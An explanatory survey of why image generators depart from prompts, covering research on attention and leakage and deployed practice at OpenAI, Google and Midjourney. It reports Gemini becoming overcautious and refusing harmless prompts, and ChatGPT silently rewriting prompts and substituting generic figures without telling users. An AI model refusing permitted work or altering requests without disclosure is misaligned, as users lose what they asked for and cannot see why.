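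A better encoder can still mix up two objects. In *semantic leakage*, properties of one object pass to another that resembles it, as when a horse gets a cow's ears. *Follow the Flow* (2025) studied leakage in two versions of FLUX, which relies mainly on T5. The researchers encoded each affected object separately with its own modifiers, as in "standing zebra", and substituted the resulting vectors into the encoding of the full prompt. Leakage fell to 20 percent of prompts on one version and 14 percent on the other, well below the rates for a method that confines each object to a box in the picture. Since the researchers changed only the encoder's output, this is strong evidence that the leakage they removed began there. They selected for leakage of this kind, so we can't infer from the result how much leakage begins elsewhere.

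### Missing objects

Older models often left out objects. *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement* (2024) reports a manual check of Stable Diffusion 2.1, in which 2.5 percent of images were wrong for prompts with one object, 50.4 percent for two and 86.0 percent for three. More than 90 percent of the wrong images were missing an object.

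One cause lies in *cross-attention*, the operation through which the prompt influences the picture. The network divides the picture into patches and computes a query vector *q* for each patch and a key vector *k* for each token of the prompt. The share of attention that patch *i* gives to token *n* is

*A*[*i*, *n*] = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₙ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The patch then takes in information from the tokens in these proportions. The shares add up to 1 for each patch, but no rule requires every token to get a large share somewhere. If all the patches favour "doctor" over "bicycle", the model may draw no bicycle.

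Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, added the missing rule to Stable Diffusion without retraining it. At each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, their program finds the patch that gives the most attention to each object word. It then computes the loss

*L* = maxₛ ( 1 − maxᵢ *A*[*i*, *s*] ),

where *s* runs over the object words. If the highest share is 0.7 for "doctor" and 0.1 for "bicycle", the loss is 0.9, and it comes entirely from the bicycle. The program shifts the half-finished picture in the direction that reduces this loss, and then denoising continues. At three of the steps it repeats the shift until every object word reaches a minimum share, which rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and then 0.8. It also averages each patch's share with those of its neighbours, because otherwise a single patch that looked like part of an animal could satisfy the rule.

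Attend-and-Excite tested its method on 276 prompts, each with two animals, two coloured objects or one of each, and made 64 images per prompt. CLIP can give a picture of only a cat a high score for "a cat and a dog", so the paper scored the two objects separately and kept the lower score. This score was at least 7 percent higher than with plain Stable Diffusion. In addition, 65 people compared sets of images from four methods and chose the set that best matched the prompt. Attend-and-Excite received 91 percent of the votes for pairs of animals and 77 to 78 percent for the other prompts, while plain Stable Diffusion received between 2 and 14 percent. The votes rank the methods but do not show how many images still lacked an object.

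Colours also improved, although the loss uses only the object words. Chefer and colleagues explain that the vector for "cat" in "a blue cat" already contains some information about the colour, so increasing attention to "cat" also helps make it blue. This is plausible, but the effect depends on how well the text encoder keeps the colours of different objects separate.

Generation can also fail when every object word receives enough attention. *CoCoNO* (2024) describes failed pictures of a bear and a deer in which both words had strong attention, but in the same place. Self-attention, which passes information between patches, had joined the patches there into a single region, so both words applied to one animal. A request for a parrot and a monkey produced two parrots with monkey-like feet.

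### Properties that leak

Many newer generators are diffusion transformers, which process the tokens of the prompt and the patches of the picture together. Every patch can attend to every word and every other patch, so when a prompt asks for a cow and a horse, the cow's features can reach the horse by several routes. In *DeLeaker*, Ventura, Toker and colleagues (2026) altered these routes separately in FLUX.1-dev to test which ones matter.

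Their program first locates each animal. In the early denoising steps, it marks the patches whose attention to the word "horse" is well above average, and does the same for "cow". It then makes three changes:

- It blocks attention from the horse's patches to the word "cow", and from the cow's patches to "horse".
- It blocks unusually strong attention between the two groups of patches, but leaves weaker links in place because the animals may need to interact.
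- It strengthens the link between each animal's patches and its own word.

The team collected 1,130 images with visible leakage, mostly of similar animals, and used DeLeaker to generate each one again with the same prompt and seed. On the 840 images of animal pairs, a judge model, which assesses images in place of a human rater, rated 56 percent as improved and 19 percent as worse. Human raters, who saw a sample of 60 prompts, found improvement in 68 percent of cases. The judge model's ratings are rough, since their rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.43.

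Every test image was a known failure, so almost any change had some chance of improving it. One comparison method, which added an instruction not to mix the animals, gives a rough idea of that chance. FLUX is not trained to obey such an instruction, yet 35 percent of the images improved and 29 percent got worse. Describing each animal's appearance in the prompt improved 47 percent. DeLeaker's advantage is therefore smaller than 56 percent suggests, though still substantial.

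Strengthening the link to the animal's own word contributed most to the improvement. Used alone, it produced 90 percent as many major improvements as the full method, while the full method without it produced only 54 percent as many. Blocking attention between the groups of patches barely changed the results, and blocking attention between the words made them worse. Ventura and colleagues conclude that leakage comes from faulty alignment between text and image, not from either one alone.

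That conclusion goes too far, because their program blocks attention between words inside the image generator, after the text encoder has already mixed them. It therefore cannot test the cause that *Follow the Flow* identified. A stronger link to the word "horse" could also compensate for a fault that began elsewhere. The two experiments are compatible if leakage can start in the encoder and the generator can either amplify or correct it.

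### Errors that survive from coarse to fine

Visual autoregressive models generate images from coarse scales to fine ones. Qiao and colleagues looked for where errors enter this process in Infinity, an open family of such models. They needed prompts that still caused failures, so they had a language model write them, then filtered and checked the results. Their benchmark has 411 prompts of about 20 words each. On average, a prompt tests 4.05 of five skills: giving attributes to the right objects, placing objects correctly, showing the right action, including a specified part of an object, and producing a coherent scene.

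Another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, scores each image on the whole prompt and on each skill the prompt tests. The largest Infinity model scored 96 out of 100 for scenes but only 65 for actions and 57 for spatial relations. Its overall score was 65.8, close to the 67.1 of FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model. The prompts were intended to expose failures in Infinity, so this comparison of the two kinds of model is not neutral.

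The team then inspected the intermediate scales of failed images. One prompt asked for a man carrying a folded chair behind a bicycle with a basket. By the fifth scale, a 12-by-12 grid, the picture had a sidewalk, a man and a bicycle with a basket, but the man seemed to be pushing or riding the bicycle and held no clear chair. The later scales sharpened the picture without correcting these errors. Qiao and colleagues call this pattern *scale-wise persistence* and add that the scale at which the error becomes fixed varies between images.

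The pattern makes sense, since each scale is conditioned on the coarser ones. But the evidence comes from inspection and one worked example, with no count of how many early errors later scales repair. The pattern also may not be unique to autoregressive models. Chefer and colleagues stopped intervening halfway through denoising because the last steps of a diffusion model no longer move objects.

To reduce the errors, Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned Infinity with more weight on the tokens it found hard to predict. Each token consists of bits. During training, the model predicts each token from the prompt and the correct preceding tokens, and its confidence *c* is the average probability it gives to the correct bits. The weight of the token in the training loss is

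*m* = (0.7 − *c*) / 0.4, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A token with confidence above 0.7 therefore has no effect. Since a bit has only two values, guessing gives a confidence of 0.5 and a weight of one half. Only tokens for which the model gives the wrong value a higher probability can get full weight. The method also balances the contributions of the different scales so that the fine ones, which have the most tokens, do not dominate. Another term discourages changes on prompts that the model already handled correctly.

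The team compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, in which every token counts equally:

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Confidence-weighted | Total gain | Part due to weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-2B | 50.83 | 57.30 | 58.13 | 7.30 | 0.83 |
| Infinity-8B-512 | 56.42 | 63.80 | 64.77 | 8.35 | 0.97 |
| Infinity-8B | 65.77 | 66.35 | 67.49 | 1.72 | 1.14 |

On the two weaker models, nearly 90 percent of the gain comes from the extra training data. The weighting accounts for most of the gain only on Infinity-8B, where the total gain is small and the score for object parts fell from 76.6 to 72.0. The weighting helped overall on all three models, but differences of about one point on a single judge's scale are weak evidence. They also don't test the persistence claim, since extra training on difficult tokens could help whether or not later scales can repair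 an error.

### Habits learned after pre-training

After an image model has learned from captioned pictures, developers often train it further, for example to raise its scores from a judge model. This can introduce visual tendencies that nobody requested. If the score depends only on whether an image shows four monkeys, the lighting can change from noon to sunset without affecting it. If warm light also raises the score slightly, training will push the model towards sunsets even for prompts that don't mention one.

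A critic that gives feedback in words can also pass on a habit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* by deliberately planting a habit. They studied a type of training in which a vision-language model, the critic, looks at a faulty image and writes an improved prompt. A copy of the image model, the teacher, receives the improved prompt. Training moves the original model, which still sees only the user's prompt, towards the teacher's predictions.

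The user's prompt was already correct, so the critic has to write a longer one to give the teacher any new information. If someone requests four brown monkeys and gets three, for example, the critic cannot correct the number in the prompt because it already says "four". In the team's experiments, the critic typically expanded a 10-word prompt to between 22 and 25 words, and in 59 to 74 percent of cases it added a setting or lighting that the user had not mentioned.

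For the planted habit, the team added one line to the critic's instructions, telling it always to describe the scene in warm, golden sunset light, and left its instructions for finding errors unchanged. Before training, between 1.4 and 2.7 percent of the images from three open models showed a sunset. After training with either of two existing methods, between 82 and nearly 100 percent did. Training with critics that favoured cold light or the look of vintage film also shifted the images toward those styles.

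The team also worked out why the sunset outweighs the correction. Let *v*(*p*) be the network's prediction for the same noisy picture under the prompt *p*, and consider four prompts:

- *c* is the user's prompt, "four brown monkeys".
- *h* is the user's prompt changed to match the faulty image, "three brown monkeys".
- *r* is the critic's version, with four monkeys on a mossy log at sunset.
- *r̃* is the critic's version with three monkeys.

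Training on the critic's version moves the model by *v*(*r*) − *v*(*c*), which equals

[ *v*(*r*) − *v*(*r̃*) ] − [ *v*(*c*) − *v*(*h*) ] + [ *v*(*r̃*) − *v*(*h*) ].

Both *v*(*r*) − *v*(*r̃*) and *v*(*c*) − *v*(*h*) represent the change from three monkeys to four, so they largely cancel. The remaining term, *v*(*r̃*) − *v*(*h*), keeps three monkeys and adds only the log and the sunset, so the model learns mostly about the scenery. Across 1,146 faulty images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, only 5.7 percent of the change at high noise levels, where the layout forms, was in the direction of the correction.

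The proposed remedy is to train on *v*(*r*) − *v*(*r̃*) alone, added to the prediction for the user's own prompt. With the same sunset critic, sunsets then stayed between 1.2 and 2.4 percent on all three models, and agreement with the prompt improved. The most convincing test put the scenery term back in measured amounts. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with agreement scored on GenEval2, an automated check of requested content:

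| Weight of the scenery term | Agreement score | Images with a sunset |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 2.2% |
| 0 | 30.2 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.2 | 95.4% |
| 1.0 | 23.6 | 99.5% |
| 2.0 | 16.0 | 99.6% |

At a weight of 0.5, nearly every image has a sunset. The agreement score is still far above its starting value because GenEval2 doesn't penalise lighting that nobody requested, so a developer who watched only this score would have thought the training run was successful. The experiment does not show how often training on a score alone produces such unrequested features, since the sunsets came from the critic's text.

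Ordinary critics have weaker tendencies, but these also carry over to the trained model. With the normal critic and no planted sunset, training on the full revisions reduced the share of plain backgrounds on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 62 to 48 percent. In one run with the scenery term at full strength, the critic mentioned warm light in 4.5 percent of its revisions, and 26 percent of the trained model's images showed a sunset. The remedy raised the share of plain backgrounds to about 75 percent. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign that the critic's scenery was kept out of the images, but no user requested this change in the model's defaults.

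The team could trace the sunset because they had written the critic's instructions and could retrain the model so that it didn't add sunsets. Users of a closed commercial system have neither advantage, so if every picture included a sunset that the revised prompt didn't mention, they could not tell whether it came from the training pictures, guidance or later training.

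## How deployed systems build in departures or suppress them

The developer of a closed system is better placed to know where such a sunset came from, and several developers have published part of the answer. In announcements and guides, they have stated what they wanted a system to do and described particular failures. Users have also described failures in complaints posted online. These records are evidence of intent and of isolated failures, but they do not show how often ordinary users get a picture that departs from their prompt. The percentages that developers publish mostly come from prompts they picked because they expected problems.

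### DALL-E 2 and the unspecified firefighter

In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL-E 2 to vary the race or gender of the people it drew when a prompt, such as "firefighter", left it unspecified. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. The system has to draw firefighters in some proportion, and the world's population was one of several targets OpenAI could have chosen. About half of the world's people are women but few firefighters are, and the training pictures may match neither figure.

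OpenAI also said that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but it did not give the starting figure. If 12 is the ratio of two percentages, the earlier one was at most 8.3 percent, and the later one could have been anywhere up to 100 percent.

OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level". Users suspected that it was adding words to their prompts. In NBC News' *No quick fix*, a tester named Woolf described the rumoured method as randomly adding "male" or "female", or "Black", "Asian" or "Caucasian". Some users tested this by asking for a person holding a sign and ending the prompt at "that says". They reported signs with words such as "black" or "female", as one would expect if OpenAI had added text to the end of the prompt.

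OpenAI had earlier filtered explicit pictures out of its training data as a safety measure, and its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that women appear disproportionately in the sexual images that such a filter removes. Partly for this reason, the company loosened the broad filters for DALL-E 3 and relied more on narrow ones. A developer can therefore shift a model's defaults unintentionally and without changing anyone's prompt.

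### DALL-E 3: long captions, then long prompts

OpenAI trained DALL-E 3, released in 2023, on detailed machine-written captions, so the model needed detailed prompts, which few users write.

*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes how the team prepared captions for training an image generator. They built a captioning program and fine-tuned it on long descriptions that covered the background, colours, style and visible text as well as the main subject. One photograph from the web, of rhubarb in a jar, originally came with the text "23 (19 of 30) 1200". Its new caption described the rhubarb's reds and greens and the gravel under the jar. It also said that the rhubarb was waiting to be pickled, while a version of the program trained to write short captions called it rhubarb liqueur, so at least one of the two captions contained an invented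 detail.

The DALL-E 3 team trained image models on different mixtures of machine-written and original captions. Models trained with more machine-written captions produced images that matched the text better, and DALL-E 3 used 95 percent machine-written captions. The team mixed in original captions to keep the image model from depending on patterns in the machine-written ones, such as starting every caption with "a".

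Faults in the captions carried over to the pictures. The captioner often invented the species of a plant or bird, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable when a prompt named a species. DALL-E 3 was also unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of", which the team attributed to the captioner's trouble with positions.

An image model trained on long captions tends to do worse on short prompts, because they differ from its training text. Betker and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 expand each prompt to between 15 and 80 words. Their instructions included sample expansions. One turns "a man holding a sword" into a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding a sword that glows blue, and omits the word "man". Another gives a frog playing dominoes a jacket, trousers and an elderly raccoon as an opponent.

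Two of DALL-E 3's evaluations could not penalise the prompt rewriter for adding things. In the first, expanding the DrawBench prompts raised the share of images judged correct from 70.4 to 81.0 percent, but OpenAI had told the judge model to ignore objects that the original prompt didn't mention. In the second, human raters compared prompt following on another set of prompts, but they saw the expanded caption, so anything the rewriter added would have counted as something the user requested.

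In ChatGPT, OpenAI tuned GPT-4 to fill in "interesting details" when a request was vague. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* gives a mild example from spring 2024, when "generate a banana" became a request for a ripe, whole, unpeeled banana on a white background. The image model would have had to determine most of these details even without the rewrite.

OpenAI also used prompt rewriting to make the people in DALL-E 3's pictures more diverse. In an early trial they were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT to specify more diverse people when a prompt left those traits unspecified. OpenAI acknowledged side effects. One rewritten prompt about tiny potato kings and their potato citizens included a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles in the crowd. In another test, adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man in a park also changed the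 blurred park behind him.

In OpenAI's own tests, the best version had a further language model revise the prompts a second time. This raised the score for the intended behaviour from 64.0 to as much as 77.1, on a scale that is only meaningful for comparing versions. OpenAI left the step out of the released system to avoid extra delay and complexity.

Some customers disliked the result. One developer, in the forum post *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, quoted a rewritten farm scene with a Hispanic boy, his South Asian mother, his black father and his white younger brother. The developer conceded that the original prompt had not specified anyone's race, and thought the picture didn't show the variety very well. A revised prompt therefore shows what the image model received, but the image may not match it. In another thread, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write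 is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a user who had discovered the practice by accident mainly wanted OpenAI to disclose it so that customers could decide whether to accept it.

### Replacing restricted content

Developers can keep a system from drawing something by having it refuse or draw something else, and OpenAI did both with DALL-E 3. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from prompts and replaced branded objects with generic descriptions. "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii", with the floral shirt and ukulele kept, and LeBron James became a professional basketball player. An early version sometimes drew the famous person even without the name, so OpenAI expanded its list of blocked names and added a filter for finished images.

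The company then tested the system on 500 prompts from its early trial that were especially likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent of them, the image component blocked another 29.0 percent, and 0.7 percent still produced a public figure. The other 36.5 percent produced a picture without a public figure, even if the user had wanted one.

The Decoder, a technology news site, called this "essentially a stealth moderation system". For a user with a harmless purpose, a generic politician on a beach may be more useful than a refusal. But the user may mistake the substitute for a failure of the image model, whereas a refusal would make it clear that there is a rule.

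OpenAI also had a method that did not change the prompt. Innocent requests, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic, occasionally produced suggestive pictures. When a classifier detected one, the system ran the same prompt again and used the classifier during denoising to steer the picture away from such content. Users could not detect this from a revised prompt. But they had not asked for the suggestive content, so the intervention should usually have brought the picture closer to the request.

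### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure of a diversity measure was in Google's Gemini app. In early February 2024, Google added a feature that could generate images of people, built on the Imagen 2 image model. Users shared generated images of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms, and complained that Gemini would not generate images of white people. Within three weeks of the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

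In Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted the feature to work well for users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for someone walking a dog, "may want to receive a range of people", he wrote, but a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular cultural or historical context, should get exactly that.

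According to Raghavan, the tuning failed to make exceptions for prompts whose images clearly should not show a range of people, so the model generated wrong images for them. The model also became far more cautious over time than Google had intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it misclassified them as sensitive.

An exception for "a white veterinarian" is easy to write because the prompt states the race. OpenAI's 2022 rule for DALL-E 2 already covered that case, at least on paper. An exception for "a German soldier in 1943" is harder because the prompt doesn't mention race, so a rule that checks only the wording would vary the people. The picture could satisfy every atom of the prompt and still misrepresent history, which is a failure of factuality more than of faithfulness. To avoid it, the system has to work out what the date and country imply about the people.

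Google did not say whether its "tuning" meant adding text to prompts, training a model further, or both. Raghavan also noted that hallucinations are a known challenge with all language models, but that doesn't describe the wrong pictures. By his own account, Google had introduced the variety on purpose and applied it too widely.

Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on, though Raghavan said he could not guarantee that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or inaccurate results. In late August 2024, Google began to restore pictures of people with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first for paying subscribers who wrote in English. It still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals or any pictures of minors.

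### Settings that leave the choice to the user

Some developers let users decide how much a system may add. The image generator Midjourney has several settings for this, and Ideogram, another image generator, has a switch for its prompt rewriter, Magic Prompt. The Midjourney values below are for version 7, from 2025.

| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney: stylize | 0 to 1,000; normally 100 | Higher values apply more of Midjourney's own artistic style, and the picture may follow the prompt less closely |
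| Midjourney: chaos | 0 to 100; normally 0 | Higher values make the pictures from one prompt differ more from each other |
| Midjourney: weird | 0 to 3,000; normally 0 | Higher values produce stranger, less conventional pictures |
| Midjourney: raw | On or off; normally off | Turning it on reduces the automatic styling |
| Ideogram: Magic Prompt | Auto, on or off | Turning it on expands the prompt before the image model receives it |
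| OpenAI: complexity | Low, medium or high; normally high | Higher values make the model plan more before it draws |

Raising Midjourney's chaos setting doesn't necessarily make any image less faithful, because many images can satisfy a prompt and the setting can spread the results more widely among them. Stylize is above zero by default, so an ordinary Midjourney prompt gets some of the house style even if the user didn't ask for it. Using raw mode or switching off Magic Prompt doesn't remove the defaults that the image model learned in training.

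Google gave developers a similar switch for the prompt rewriter in its Imagen cloud service. DALL-E 3 had no such switch. OpenAI instead suggested adding a sentence to the prompt asking for no extra detail, but the language model that rewrote the prompt could still add it.

GPT-Image-2.6, the developer version of OpenAI's latest image model, adds a complexity setting with three levels. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends high complexity when a prompt leaves design decisions open, and illustrates the setting with a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating a championship. At all three levels, the model added a sign with the word "CHAMPIONS", which isn't in the prompt. At low complexity the trophy also had a crown, and at medium it had a laurel wreath and the shirts had crests. At high complexity the sign was in the stands instead of in front of the team. With only one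 picture per level, chance could explain these differences. High complexity is the default, even though OpenAI says elsewhere that higher complexity can "introduce unwanted changes" as well as help with dense text and complicated layouts.

Users can also state in the prompt what they don't want. OpenAI's sample prompts include "No extra text" for an advertisement and "Do not add new elements or text" for turning a sketch into a realistic image. This is easy to do, but it relies on the model handling negation, which models learn little about from training captions.

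### Claims and practice in late 2026

OpenAI now advertises how closely its image models follow prompts. When it launched Images 2.0 in April 2026, a representative quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Images 2.0* called the model "significantly better at following detailed instructions". In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) claimed that the new model was better at editing only what the user asked for and less likely to drift as instructions became more specific. The announcement included sample edits and a customer's praise as support, but no error rates. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) promised more precise edits that keep characters and products consistent. It also reported usage of 4 billion images a week, so a fault in one image per thousand would affect 4 million images a week.

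Much of this concerns editing, where departures are easier to prove because the original picture shows what should have stayed the same, much as the true high-resolution picture does in super-resolution. OpenAI is more guarded in its advice to developers than in its announcements. Its *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns that repeated edits can still change details the user meant to preserve. If part of a picture must stay identical down to the pixel, the company recommends pasting the approved edit into the original instead of relying on the prompt.

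The same guides treat additions as useful in some pictures and risky in others. One sample prompt describes an outdoor crowd in Bethel, New York, on August 16, 1969, without naming the Woodstock festival. The model therefore has to infer the stage and the clothing, and OpenAI tells users to check them for historical accuracy. For a slide with market figures, the 2.6 guide tells users to check "any extra percentage the model adds". An invented percentage is more serious than a crown added to a paper trophy because a reader may act on it.

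How much of the rewriting users can see depends on how they access the model. Developers receive the revised prompt, but the revision is automatic, and OpenAI lists no option to turn it off among its image tool's settings, which include size, quality and format. People using ChatGPT can ask for the prompt, as Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* recommended for an earlier model. The answer comes from a language model, so it may not match the text the image model received.

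Developers have also begun to let models reason before generating an image. Images 2.0 introduced two levels, Instant and Thinking, according to 9to5Mac. ChatAI's *OpenAI Upgrades Image Generation With ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) reports that the model can search for information and verify its output. Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, plans an image before generating it and can use Google Search.

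Search can supply facts that a prompt calls for but doesn't contain, such as tomorrow's weather for a forecast poster. These facts are still content the user did not write, and an error in a source can end up in the picture. A model that checks its output could notice that a requested bicycle is missing before the user sees the picture. Checking helps less with a dog the user didn't request, because the model would have to guess whether the user minds.

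Planning also makes departures harder to trace. If a model adds a "CHAMPIONS" sign during planning, the sign might not appear in any revised prompt. Developers can request a reasoning summary from some of OpenAI's language models, but not from GPT-Image-2.6.

### Why developers change requests and why users object

The simplest reason to add to a prompt is that many people write short ones and want a good picture. Someone who types "poster for a school fair" may not have thought about the layout, and may find it easier to judge a finished design than to describe one. Another user may have chosen those five words carefully and want nothing added. A rewriter that sees only the prompt can't reliably tell which kind of user wrote it.

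Supporters of diversity instructions can argue that there is no neutral option for pictures of people. A picture of a doctor has to show somebody, and if the developer does nothing, the training data and guidance determine who it is. A default repeated across a very large number of pictures may also reinforce a stereotype, even if it would do little harm in a single picture. Opponents can reply that the correction may be just as indiscriminate as the bias, as it was with the potato kingdom and the German soldiers. Even a correction that works as intended replaces one unrequested mixture of people with another. OpenAI conceded that its own mixture may not match the makeup "of every, or even any, specific culture". It remains an open question who should choose the mixture, and whether users should at least be told that it was chosen for them.

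Safety is the strongest reason for not letting users opt out of prompt rewriting. If anyone could stop ChatGPT from removing the names of public figures, removing them would protect nobody. This may help explain why DALL-E 3 didn't let users turn rewriting off, since the same language model added detail, varied the people in crowds and removed famous names. But a company could let users turn off the added detail, keep the safety changes, and show the revised prompt either way. Showing it helps people who want forbidden content learn which words to avoid, but OpenAI already accepts that risk when it returns revised prompts to developers.

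## Controlled experiments on rewritten prompts and diversity instructions

A prompt rewriter may help or hurt users depending on what they want, so a test needs participants with a known goal. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) set participants the goal of reproducing a picture.

### Copying a picture with and without a rewriter

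The team ran the experiment online in December 2023. Each participant saw one of 15 target images, such as an abstract painting or a woman in a surgical mask with a basket of groceries, and had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. The model had no memory, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture again. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was in the top fifth. After exclusions, 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts remained.

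Each participant worked with one of three systems, chosen at random, and didn't know which:

- *DALL-E 2*, the older model, with no language model in between.
- *DALL-E 3 with full rewriting*, in which GPT-4 revised every prompt in the usual way.
- *DALL-E 3 with light rewriting*, in which the team put a hidden sentence before each prompt, adapted from the one OpenAI suggested, that told GPT-4 to "just use it AS IS".

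To score a prompt, the team generated ten images from it and used CLIP to convert them and the target into vectors. The score is the average cosine similarity between the ten vectors and the target's, which is 1 if they all point in the same direction. Averaging over ten images removes most of the effect of the random seed. DreamSim, a similarity measure designed to match human perception, gave much the same results.

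Participants with light rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than those with DALL-E 2, a modest gain of 0.19 standard deviations. With full rewriting, the gain was only 0.0069, so rewriting removed 58 percent of the newer model's benefit (1 − 0.0069/0.0164). The team read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

The paper's 95 percent confidence interval for the loss, 40 to 76 percent, seems too narrow. The full-rewriting group's lead over DALL-E 2 was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), so the true lead could be close to zero and the true loss close to 100 percent.

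GPT-4 also rewrote 59 percent of the comparison group's prompts, though less heavily. On a scale where 100 means identical wording, prompts averaged 77 after light rewriting and 44 after full rewriting. A group with no rewriting might have done better still, in which case 58 percent is an underestimate.

The task was close to a worst case for a rewriter. Each participant wanted one particular picture that GPT-4 couldn't see, so any detail it invented was far more likely to be wrong than right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewriting hurts people who know exactly what they want, but it provides little evidence of how rewriting affects people who don't.

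The study also leaves open how rewriting made the results worse. GPT-4 may have weakened good prompts, or it may have kept participants from learning which words worked, since the image model never received their original wording. The team could have separated these effects by rerunning the full-rewriting group's prompts with light rewriting, but did not.

### How much of the gain came from the users

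Jahani and colleagues did rerun the prompts from the other two groups, each on both models. This table shows the average scores relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts:

| Prompts written by | Drawn by DALL-E 2 | Drawn by DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced a gain of 0.0084, which is 51 percent of the total. The team attributes the other 49 percent to users adapting their prompts to what DALL-E 3 could do. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer than DALL-E 2 users' prompts, with almost the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably descriptive rather than padding.

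However, the split depends on which change comes first. If the prompts are changed before the model, they account for 12 percent of the gain and the model for 88 percent. Both calculations are correct. A longer description helps only if the model can use it, so more than a third of the gain comes from making both changes together rather than from either one alone.

Some of the users' share may not come from adaptation. A straight line fitted to the scores puts the DALL-E 3 group about 0.013 ahead on the first attempt, before anyone had seen their model's output. That lead is larger than the 0.0084 that the old prompts gained from the new model. The groups may have differed by chance, or the new model may have helped first attempts more than later ones.

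People also improve by luck when they try repeatedly. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) showed this with ten image models in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*. Participants had five attempts to reproduce an image that the same model had generated, so the model could always produce the target. Other people rated 60 percent of the attempts unsatisfactory. Participants' best attempts scored 23 percent higher on DreamSim than their first ones, but much of this improvement required no insight. A language model wrote variations of the first prompt without being given the target or any of the results. With as many tries as the participants had, its best variation achieved 52 percent of their improvement, and with 20 tries, 87 percent.

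This objection barely affects Jahani and colleagues' comparison between models, because they averaged over all ten attempts instead of picking the best. But it suggests that a rewriter would be more useful if it produced several variations and let the user choose among the images, since blind variations helped when somebody could pick the best result. DALL-E 3 instead made one revision and generated an image from it without the user's approval.

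Poor prompts did not cause every mismatch between the target and the generated image. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, judges thought in 54 percent of cases that a participant's first prompt described the target better than it described the image the model made from it.

### Rewriting on newer models

More recent tests find larger benefits from rewriting, but they measure something else. The researchers behind *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* compared plain and rewritten prompts on five open models. They used eight benchmarks whose prompts only need more detail and five whose prompts imply something they don't state. A cherry tree in winter, for example, should have bare branches, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew blossoms until a rewriter mentioned the branches. A judge model scored the percentage of each prompt's requirements that the image met:

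| Model | Needs detail: plain | Needs detail: rewritten | Needs inference: plain | Needs inference: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 69.3 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 50.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.9 | 72.2 | 39.1 | 51.8 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 73.9 | 76.9 | 40.1 | 53.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 85.3 | 87.6 | 47.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 76.9 | 86.2 | 42.0 | 61.6 |

Rewriting helped every model, most of all when the prompt left something to infer. The quality of the rewriter also mattered. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2-billion-parameter rewriter raised the inference score by only 1.8 points, while the 32-billion-parameter rewriter shown in the table raised it by 13.1.

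On DPG-Bench and DOCCI, two benchmarks with long, detailed prompts, the same model gained only 0.4 points each. These prompts most resemble those of someone copying a picture. The judge model checked for required content but not for additions, so this small gain could hide the kind of loss that Jahani and colleagues found. The two sets of results are compatible, because a rewriter is useful for working out what a prompt implies but risky when the prompt already specifies what the user wants.

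Some additions also help fulfill the request. The rewriter in *Boogu-Image-0.1* expands "five apples" into a description of where each apple goes, which helps the image model draw the right number. Other additions cause errors that are hard to notice in text, such as a flame with no clear source. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) therefore generates an image from each rewrite and has a vision-language model identify errors and the words that caused them. It uses the corrected rewrites to train a smaller rewriter that works from text alone.

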